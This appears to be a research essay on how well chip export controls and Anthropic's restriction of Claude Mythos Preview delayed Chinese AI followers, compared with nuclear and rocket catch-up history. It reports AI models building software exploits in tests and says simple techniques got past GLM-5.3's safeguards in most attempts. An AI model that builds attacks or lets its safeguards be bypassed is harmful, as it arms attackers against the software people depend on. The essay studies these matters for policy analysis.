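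The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos to show to users. A company with a large shopping or video service therefore has a legitimate reason to rent many overseas chips, and inspectors would have to check that it didn't also train language models on them.

Chinese chips are the remaining substitute. Moonshot plans to ask domestic chipmakers about using their processors for training, but a person familiar with its work said capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall.

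### The size of the compute gap

In 2025, Anson Ho of Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. OpenAI spent even more. MiniMax and Z.ai are much smaller companies and would have spent less than Anthropic even without export controls, so the ten-fold gap does not measure the controls' effect.

Larger Chinese companies have far more money. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba's capital spending rose 60% in a year to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $30 billion a year, compared with almost $40 billion for Anthropic's compute and infrastructure. The two figures cover different things, since Alibaba is buying equipment that it rents out to thousands of other businesses, but they suggest that Alibaba has more trouble getting the best chips than paying for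 them.

Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy but is short of chips, because Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia. Comparing the two sites indicates how large a single training run each country can easily support. It doesn't give the ratio of the two countries' total computing capacity, because a developer can use several sites and rent others abroad.

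In April 2026, Ho thought that the gap in training compute had grown, though not dramatically, and that the gap in total compute had probably changed little. Ho thought this was why the lag in capability had been fairly steady. But American companies were then building data centres that would each cost tens of billions of dollars, and Ho thought the capability gap was unlikely to narrow much over the following two or three years. Z.ai's chief executive had suggested that the gap might actually be widening.

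### What happened to the lag

The US lead over China in AI almost certainly shrank while the controls were in force, which at first sight counts against them. When the controls began in 2022, some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). By July 2026, the lead seemed to have shrunk to weeks. Both estimates are doubtful, since the first comes from expert guesses and the second reflects the tests on which Chinese models did best. On the ECI, scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind at that time.

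The controls may have gained time even though the lag fell, because it might have fallen further without them. With unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, DeepSeek or Alibaba might have caught up entirely. But anyone who credits the controls with a long delay has to explain why followers came so close with so much less compute. Renting chips abroad, which stayed legal for those four years, is probably part of the explanation.

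The November 2026 rule is a better test because it closes that route, but the evidence so far is mostly companies' expectations. The Business Times reports that Moonshot normally puts out a major release every six months and expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 might slip from early 2027 to the middle of that year. The time between releases would double if Moonshot lost half its compute and every stage of its work slowed in proportion.

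Other companies have given similar warnings. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its earlier pace in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Companies may have reasons to exaggerate, such as winning support from their own government or excusing a delay that has other causes. Existing rental services have until mid-February 2027 to obtain licences, so the rule's full effect cannot have appeared yet.

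Two forecasts from late November put China's future lag behind the US at about nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives nine months as an upper limit. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh, in *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), expects the American lead to grow from between three and six months to nine months.

Slower releases alone could produce an increase of that size. If each new Chinese model is three months behind the frontier at release, the lag then grows by a day each day until the next one. Releasing every twelve months instead of every six would raise the average lag from six months to nine, because the lag would range from three to fifteen months rather than from three to nine. The increase would be smaller if several Chinese developers released models at different times, and larger if each model was also trained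 with less compute and so was further behind at release.

Nine months would be only slightly longer than the eight-month lag CAISI already measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The forecasts also do not isolate the effect of chip controls. Parekh points out that Washington and the American companies acted against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation in the same month, which makes the contribution of each very hard to measure.

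### Why the effect grows at the frontier

A chip control can be weak in its first year and much stronger in its third. Suppose a leader and a follower have equal compute on the day a control begins. The leader's compute then grows 5-fold a year, the rate at which the largest training runs have grown, and the follower's grows h-fold. Both benefit equally from better algorithms, which cut the compute needed for a given capability 10-fold a year, Ho's best guess. If the leader reaches a new capability t years after the control begins, the follower's lag in reaching it is

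lag in years = t × ln(5/h) / ln(10h)

| Yearly growth in the follower's compute | Lag for a capability the leader reaches after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 months | 16.8 months |
| 2-fold | 3.7 months | 7.3 months |
| 3-fold | 1.8 months | 3.6 months |
| 5-fold | 0 months | 0 months |

The lag grows steadily as long as the follower's compute grows more slowly than the leader's. A follower with a large stockpile and rented chips may start near the last row of the table and move up as those sources run out. The calculation leaves out everything a follower learns from the leader, so real lags should be shorter. They should also stop growing if the leader's spending slows or domestic chips become plentiful.

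The compute needed for a capability falls after the leader reaches it. If it falls tenfold a year, a control that halves a follower's compute delays the follower by ln(2)/ln(10) years, or 3.6 months, on any existing capability that the follower does not yet have enough compute to reach. This delay is the same however long the control lasts. If the halved compute is already enough for a capability, the control causes no delay.

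Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability initially takes 20,000 chips running for three months. If the requirement falls 10-fold a year, about 750 chips will be enough after 17 months, and a follower can rent that many while staying below the threshold of the November rule. Lowering the threshold to 75 chips would delay this by another year at that rate, but officials would have to check at least ten times as many small customers. Once someone publishes suitable weights, an attacker can skip training and needs only enough chips to run the model.

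### AI-assisted research

A lead in compute may also become a lead in research. A leader can run many copies of its best model as research assistants, while a follower has weaker models and fewer chips to run them on. Ho argues that this could widen the capability gap even if the ratio of their compute stayed the same. In April 2026, Ho thought the gains from AI research assistants were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

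In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that the company's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

Neither figure measures how much faster research went. The first relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the amount of code is a poor guide to useful results. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study of other programmers in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Research also needs compute to test ideas, which favours the companies with the most chips but limits how much extra assistants can speed up their work.

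Faster research by the leader may not lengthen the follower's lag much. In the earlier example of a follower that learns from the leader at φ = 3 and also does some of its own research, doubling the leader's speed raised the lag only from 3.2 months to 3.6. In this model, the lag cannot exceed four months unless φ falls, however fast the leader becomes. φ could fall if leaders withhold their best models and new methods, or if followers lack the compute to reproduce what they learn.

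Followers can also use AI assistants, including American ones. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list help from American models, smuggled chips and distillation among the sources of Chinese capability. They separate these from China's own compute, talent and data to work out what would happen if American companies slowed down. A follower that depends on American models would slow down too, while one with enough chips and researchers of its own could keep going.

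### Whether scarcity makes followers more efficient

Some observers think chip shortages force followers to invent better methods. A developer with little compute has a strong reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it. A leader may prefer a proven method, because a failed run at its scale wastes far more money. As examples, Ho cites DeepSeek's way of shrinking the memory a model uses for earlier text and the reinforcement learning method behind R1. A newer example is Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released in November 2026. Z.ai says a new design lets this 750-billion-parameter model match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

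Ho doubts that followers find improvements in AI methods faster than leaders do, because leaders can run more and larger experiments. Transformer-based language models, the scaling laws that predict how they improve with size, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. DeepSeek's methods show that a developer short of chips can do excellent research, but DeepSeek might have done at least as much with more chips.

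If a shortage of chips leads a follower to develop and publish a more efficient method, the compute needed to reach existing capabilities falls for everyone, including groups that the controls never affected, even if some developers benefit more than others. Smaller models also need less memory. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model with 750 billion parameters takes up 375 gigabytes, compared with 1,500 for one with 3 trillion. A control that keeps a large Chinese developer further from the frontier could therefore bring an older capability within reach of smaller groups sooner.

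## How long the restriction of Claude Mythos Preview held

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview is easier to judge than chip controls, which affect so many developers and abilities that it is hard to say when a control has stopped working. The restriction concerned one model and mainly one skill, breaking into computer systems, and several organisations have since compared newer models with Anthropic's.

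### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, together with Project Glasswing, which gave more than 40 technology companies early access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software and in widely used open-source programs. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic offered participants $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security work. News of the model had leaked two weeks earlier through a badly configured website system, so rivals would have known of it even without the announcement.

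Mythos Preview's hacking skill came with general improvements that every leading company was pursuing; Anthropic had not trained it specially for hacking. Others could therefore reach the same skill without using the model.

The model was far ahead of its predecessors. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months older. It failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment.

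Two academic benchmarks measure whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws, all since repaired, in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. A program checks for 16 levels of progress, from triggering the flaw to taking full control of the software. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview gained full control with 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model did so with the same software tools. ExploitGym covers 898 repaired flaws in a wider range of software. With two hours for each task, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15.

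Finding flaws was a much less exclusive skill than exploiting them. The security expert Bruce Schneier points out that a company called Aisle found the same flaws as Anthropic with older, cheaper models that anyone could use (Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*). He adds that finding a flaw is easier than turning it into an attack, which favours defenders for now. Anthropic mainly withheld the ability to build attacks, so tests of that ability are the best measure of when followers caught up.

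### How long people expected it to last

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer on the day of the announcement that open-weight models would take about six months to match the leading models at finding flaws. Later that month, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio estimated that Chinese models were about six months behind in general, according to Fortune (2026).

People at Anthropic expected a longer lead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated at a company event on financial services that Chinese models were six to 12 months behind and that businesses had roughly that long to fix their software (PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*). On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic predicted that models as capable as Mythos would be widely available in six to 12 months, or between late November 2026 and late May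 2027.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave the longest estimate. On 13 April, he predicted that other companies would have similar systems in a few months and that open-weight Chinese models would follow "a year to a year and a half later" (Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026)). That would be between April and October 2027 if he was counting from April, or later if he was counting from the other companies' models.

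Bengio and Amodei were describing past lags, which are good forecasts only if the new model is an ordinary step forward. Mythos Preview was a larger step, about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills by Epoch AI's estimate. Open-weight models were usually four to seven months behind the frontier in these skills, so at their normal pace they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview, which is close to Clark's forecast.

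### American rivals

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview. On 30 April, AISI announced that GPT-5.5 had finished "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts, one fewer than Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of narrow tasks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the promised head start for defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

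The two models were less alike than these results suggested. Epoch AI explains that some early comparisons used an older version of Mythos Preview, and that both models scored near the maximum on many of the tests. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Mythos Preview also beat GPT-5.5 by a wide margin on ExploitBench (The Decoder, *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*).

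By late June, 11 weeks after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI had narrowed the gap further. Its specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, outperformed Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5, on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

OpenAI was already working towards the same abilities when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, since it cannot have built GPT-5.5 in the few weeks between the two. Withholding Mythos Preview could therefore hardly have slowed OpenAI. Attackers gained less from OpenAI's progress than the dates alone suggest, because OpenAI also requires organisations to register before they can use its most capable model for security work. But from GPT-5.5 onwards, keeping the capability away from attackers depended on both companies' checks.

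### The order of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms, so that it withheld only the most dangerous uses from the public instead of the whole model. Mythos 5 went only to vetted organisations. Fable 5, the public version, is the same model but doesn't respond to prompts about computer security, biology or chemistry, according to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*.

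Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using either version, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed it, according to Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. The government did not publish the order, so most of what is known about its terms comes from Anthropic. The company said that officials were worried about ways of getting round the models' safeguards (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*). Anthropic believed there had been a misunderstanding, and warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially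 stop the release of new frontier models (The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*).

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order. Nobody can train a model of that size in four days, so Z.ai must have done almost all the work before the order and could at most have changed the release date in response. Even its next model, GLM-5.3, which used the same base model with more training, took another two months to appear.

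GLM-5.2 also did not provide the capabilities that the order had cut off. CAISI judged its cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, before announcing Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2's release is therefore not evidence that the order failed.

The order lasted 18 days and probably had little effect on followers. It could have interrupted a developer that was collecting Fable 5's answers for distillation, but for no more than those 18 days. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout.

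### Kimi K3 in July

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. It was the strongest Chinese model of its time on general tests. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, jointly examined its hacking ability and published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for leading American models. Kimi K3 did not gain full control with any of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models did so with 20 on average. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the American scores describe what vetted users could get, not the public.

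On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and finished the whole attack once in 10 attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 was slightly better than Opus 4.6, which had averaged 16 steps, but well short of Mythos Preview's 22 in its first AISI test. That puts Kimi K3 about five months behind on this test, which is an ordinary lag, but it had not yet reached the capability that Anthropic withheld in April.

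The Decoder suggests that training on Claude's answers could explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. If Moonshot trained it largely on answers about programming and general knowledge, as American officials allege, the model would have picked up those abilities but not the ones Anthropic kept back. Kimi K3's weakness is the best sign that the restriction delayed a follower, but Moonshot may simply not have trained it for security work, which would produce the same results.

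### GLM-5.3 in August

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Unlike Anthropic, Z.ai deliberately trained its model for security work, by letting it practise in controlled environments (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). The table shows Z.ai's published results, as Baptista and Chen report them for Reuters.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
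| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Exploit tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Exploit tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. It also gained less from extra time, completing another 25 tasks when given four more hours, while Mythos 5 completed another 66.

The ExploitBench score still more than doubled in two months without a new base model, from the 24.4% that the government testers measured for GLM-5.2 to the 54.4% that Z.ai measured. The two figures come from different testers, so the exact increase is uncertain, but it suggests that a follower with a good general model can add this skill quickly through further training alone.

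Z.ai also restricted its model briefly, giving it to selected security partners first and holding back the weights for about two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. After the delay, Z.ai published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

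Anthropic conceded on 29 September that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). If the attempts were independent, a difference of six successes could easily be due to chance. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

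Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with the April model, while Z.ai compared it with the stronger June model, so their results don't contradict each other. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning people about an open-weight competitor, but the US government's testers reached a similar conclusion. They estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

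Other evidence is less favourable to GLM-5.3. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar assessment. Epoch AI estimated in October that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cyber capability. Counting back from the model's August release gives January or February, before Mythos Preview was announced. GLM-5.3 probably matched Mythos Preview at building individual exploits, but there is less reason to think it did so at every kind of attack.

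### Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. The model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 with 3 trillion parameters, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights on 4 November (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Moonshot said it had removed hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

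In December, AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, which had stronger defences than the earlier ones. One represents a small company with up-to-date antivirus software on every machine. Both models used the same tools, and AISI turned off Mythos 5's safeguards. Neither model finished the hardest network. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any task, and a successful run cost about $42 (Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*).

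If Moonshot did remove the hacking data, the result suggests that hacking skill is hard to separate from the rest of a model's ability. Mythos Preview had acquired the skill without special training, and Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have kept most of it after Moonshot tried to take it out. Nobody outside the company knows how much data it removed or how the model would have scored without the removal.

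Kimi K3.1 Pro gives a cautious date for the end of the original restriction because Mythos 5 is stronger than the April model. Readers who doubt that GLM-5.3 was good enough can date the end to early November, after about seven months. Those who accept Anthropic's own comparison would date it to late August, after a little less than five months.

By either date, Clark's forecast for open-weight models was much too long, and Stamos's was close. Amodei's range of six to 12 months, counted from the announcement, includes November but not August. On 22 May, Anthropic's researchers predicted that it would take at least six more months, but both models arrived sooner. By the company's later account, it took only about three.

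### How much time the restriction added

The weights of GLM-5.3 appeared about 4.7 months after 7 April. If an unrestricted model would have had the usual lag of four to seven months, the restriction added at most about three weeks. The comparison is rough, because a seven-month lag would make the added time negative.

Moonshot's release date for the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro was 4.9 months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, which is again within the usual range.

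Nobody released a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview without restrictions in April 2026, so nobody can observe how quickly followers would have matched an unrestricted model. GPT-5.5 is the closest comparison, but it was weaker at building exploits.

One argument for a larger effect is that followers could have distilled an unrestricted Mythos Preview. A follower that started on 7 April and needed three months to collect answers and train on them would have finished in early July, about seven weeks before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Kimi K3's poor results in July fit this argument, because Moonshot had no access to a model whose answers would have taught Kimi K3 to hack. But Anthropic would presumably have put safeguards on a public version, as it did with Fable 5, and a distiller would have had to get past them. Withholding the model completely may therefore have gained less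 than seven weeks compared with releasing it with safeguards.

The announcement may also have shortened Anthropic's lead by spurring rivals on. Z.ai explicitly presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's policy of restricted access, and another Chinese company, 360, had claimed in June to have a system equal to Mythos. But after the earlier leak, Anthropic no longer had the option of staying silent.

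Defenders used the months they had. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, as Fasano and colleagues note, but repairs were slower. Amodei said in the spring that Mythos had found tens of thousands of flaws that Anthropic could not announce, because only a small fraction had been fixed. Even if the restriction added only a few weeks to the lag, early access let defenders work with the model for almost five months before attackers could download an equivalent, whereas a general release in April would have given both sides access on the same day.

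Lawfare argues that dangerous models cannot be kept from bad actors, and that governments should prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. That was not quite possible by the end of 2026. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 needs about 160 gigabytes of memory and Kimi K3.1 Pro about 1,500, far more than a gaming graphics card holds. But a criminal group could already run either model on a rented server.

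The consequences seem to have been mild so far. On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is only limited evidence of safety, though. Attackers who run their own copy leave no records with a provider, and investigators may never learn which model they used. Criminals also need time to build a new tool into their work. But if GLM-5.3 had let unskilled people break into well-defended companies at will, some sign of it should have appeared in those first weeks.

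## Catch-up in nuclear weapons and rockets

Followers took about five to seven months to match Claude Mythos Preview. In nuclear weapons and rockets, followers took years or decades, and many never succeeded. Governments tried to deny them nearly everything they needed, from uranium ore to finished engines, so these cases help show which kinds of denial gain time.

### How long the first nuclear followers took

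The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the first hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, in 1952. The dates in the table come from *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), which reprints a 1995 study by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi.

| Country | First atomic test | Years behind the US | Length of project in years | First hydrogen bomb test | Years from atomic to hydrogen bomb |
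|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – | 3 | 1952 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | 4 | 1953 | 4 |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 | 5 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 15 | 5 | 1968 | 8 |
| China | 1964 | 19 | 9 | 1967 | 3 |

The lag grew from 4 years to 19 mainly because the later followers started their projects later. France and China did not start until about 1955, which accounts for ten years of each country's lag. None of the four followers worked faster than the United States, although all of them knew that a bomb was possible and two knew the American design in detail.

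Followers did better with the hydrogen bomb. Three of the four took less time than the United States to get from their first atomic bomb to their first hydrogen bomb, and China took less than three years. Doubts about whether early designs could work had slowed the Americans, while followers knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible. The Soviet figure is based on a 1953 device of a more limited type. The Soviet Union tested a weapon comparable to the American one in November 1955, six years after its first atomic bomb, but that interval was still slightly shorter than the American one.

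Fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs, was the input that other countries could most easily deny. Producing it is the most difficult step in building a bomb, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). Production requires uranium ore and large industrial plants, which are harder to hide or smuggle than a document.

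### What the Soviet Union learned from the American bomb

Soviet physicists had studied whether a bomb was possible during the war, but their government had given them only modest resources. Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work, and Stalin then ordered a crash programme. The new threat from the United States also gave him a reason to act, so the proof that a bomb would work does not fully explain the change.

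The Smyth Report, an official history of the American programme, helped guide the Soviet project. The US government put it on public sale within days of Hiroshima, and one copy cost its owner 35 cents (Arms Control Wonk, 2011). The report left out the design of the bombs but disclosed that the Americans had produced both enriched uranium and plutonium. The United States had paid for both routes at once because it didn't know which would succeed. Knowing that both had worked, Soviet planners could safely concentrate on plutonium first.

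In June 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that developed the American atomic bomb, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of it. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, already had a team working on its own design but decided that copying the American bomb would be safer. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the original.

Khariton told The Independent that the stolen plans Fuchs supplied had brought the first Soviet test forward by two or three years. This seems at first to conflict with his statement, quoted by MacKenzie, that Fuchs's information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work". In *The Khariton version*, written with Smirnov, he also rejected the claim that spies deserved more credit for the bomb than physicists.

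Both statements could be true. A proven design spares a team from working on designs that fail, but the team still has to repeat the measurements, train its staff and build the factories. When Khariton asked for 70 people to staff the first design laboratory, officials wondered why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number.

### Uranium and the failed American forecasts

American officials expected a shortage of uranium to hold the Soviet Union back. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that the United States had a near-monopoly on ore that was at least 50% uranium, while the Soviet Union often had to use ore with only 1 or 2%. The Americans and British bought up supplies in other countries, and Western governments restricted exports of equipment that could help process uranium.

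The shortage did slow the Soviet project. According to the Nuclear Museum, Soviet scientists achieved their first chain reaction in December 1946. They did not have a production reactor working properly until the autumn of 1948, but they had a bomb within a year of that.

The Soviet Union got uranium from several sources despite the shortage. It seized uranium in Germany at the end of the war, which Soviet participants said saved at least a year, and it took ore from Czechoslovakia. It also had deposits in the Ural Mountains that Western analysts had no direct evidence of. Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*, traces the search for domestic ore to a radium mine that prospectors found in Central Asia at the end of the 19th century.

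In October 1946, American intelligence forecast that the first Soviet bomb would come between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, analysts thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable, according to the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. They repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. One poorly informed office gave mid-1953 again in September, three days before President Truman announced the test, according to the National Security Archive.

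Other guesses were worse. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American project, predicted that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, and Truman thought it never would (War on the Rocks). Groves doubted that Soviet industry could support such a project.

The analysts had evidence that should have made them doubt their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves. In early 1947, a source at a German chemical plant reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of a purified metal used in uranium production. The United States made three to five tons of it a year. The shipments implied that Soviet factories could be producing far more uranium than the known reserves could supply. The analysts kept their estimate and concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly.

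Steury partly blames the forecasting errors on the use of American experience as a timetable, but a simple calculation suggests that the timetable was sound and the starting date was wrong. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from their first chain reaction to their first bomb. In June 1947, the analysts assumed as a worst case that the Soviet Union had just achieved its first chain reaction and would proceed at the American pace, which put the first Soviet bomb in January 1950. The first Soviet chain reaction had taken place in December 1946, and adding 31 months to that date gives July 1949, about a month before the test.

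The match may be partly luck, since the Soviet Union had advantages and handicaps that the Americans did not. But the worst-case date was much closer to the truth than the "most probable" one, which depended on the uranium shortage. People who deny a follower an input can easily overestimate their lead if they assume the denial is working.

### The Nth Country Experiment

By the early 1960s, American officials worried that many more countries might build nuclear weapons. Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, decided to test how close a country could get to building one without secret information. It called this hypothetical country the "Nth" country because nobody knew which would be next.

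In the spring of 1964, Livermore gave the task to two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of them had designed a weapon. They could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers, but they had to avoid classified material. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give them a hint.

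Livermore expected the work to take a year, but it took about three calendar years and three person-years. The team chose the harder of the two basic types of bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers pointed out that a government in a hurry might have chosen differently. In April 1967, the laboratory held a "hypothetical test", in which experts assessed how the design would have performed. One of them told Dobson that the explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima.

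The National Security Archive (2025) published newly declassified records of the experiment, with nearly all the technical content removed. The physicists acknowledged two advantages over the Los Alamos scientists, the knowledge that a bomb could be built and 20 years of published research in neighbouring fields. The laboratory also estimated that they were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and their supervisor did not think that just any three physicists could have done it.

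The experiment shows that by the 1960s, keeping designs secret could no longer prevent a capable country from designing a bomb. It shows much less about how soon such a country would have one, because nobody built the weapon or produced any plutonium. The team estimated that a plutonium plant would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred staff, whereas a handful of people had produced the design.

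### Know-how that the documents left out

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that even a complete set of documents would leave a follower with much to learn, because building a bomb depends on tacit knowledge. They note that in 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of designing the first bomb. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not expected.

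Britain's project is a good test of the argument, because its scientists had both documents and experience. More than 20 of them had worked at Los Alamos. After the United States ended the collaboration in 1946, they wrote down what they remembered, hoping to avoid repeating the work. Britain had planned a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for both reactors and weapons, but by 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. The British took five years and produced a design different from the American one. Each scientist had seen only part of the original project, and even when the team knew what a component should be like, they still had to work out how to make it.

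Livermore had an even better start. When it opened in 1952, its staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written, yet its first two test weapons both failed, and one didn't even destroy the tower that held it. Inexperience was only part of the reason, because Livermore had deliberately tried something new instead of copying a proven weapon.

*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in a CIA journal, adds the case of Pakistan. In 1982, China reportedly gave Pakistan a tested design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs, but this seems to have made little difference to how quickly Pakistan progressed. MacKenzie quotes an American official as saying that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

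The evidence has weaknesses, and MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge most of them. Every early project had to produce fissile material as well as design a weapon, so its total length does not show how long the design took. Some countries were in more of a hurry than others. The first tests outside the United States appear to have succeeded, which is surprising if the missing know-how was as important as the argument implies. Most followers took only a short time to get from their first weapon to a hydrogen bomb, which suggests that know-how matters less once a country has built its first weapon.

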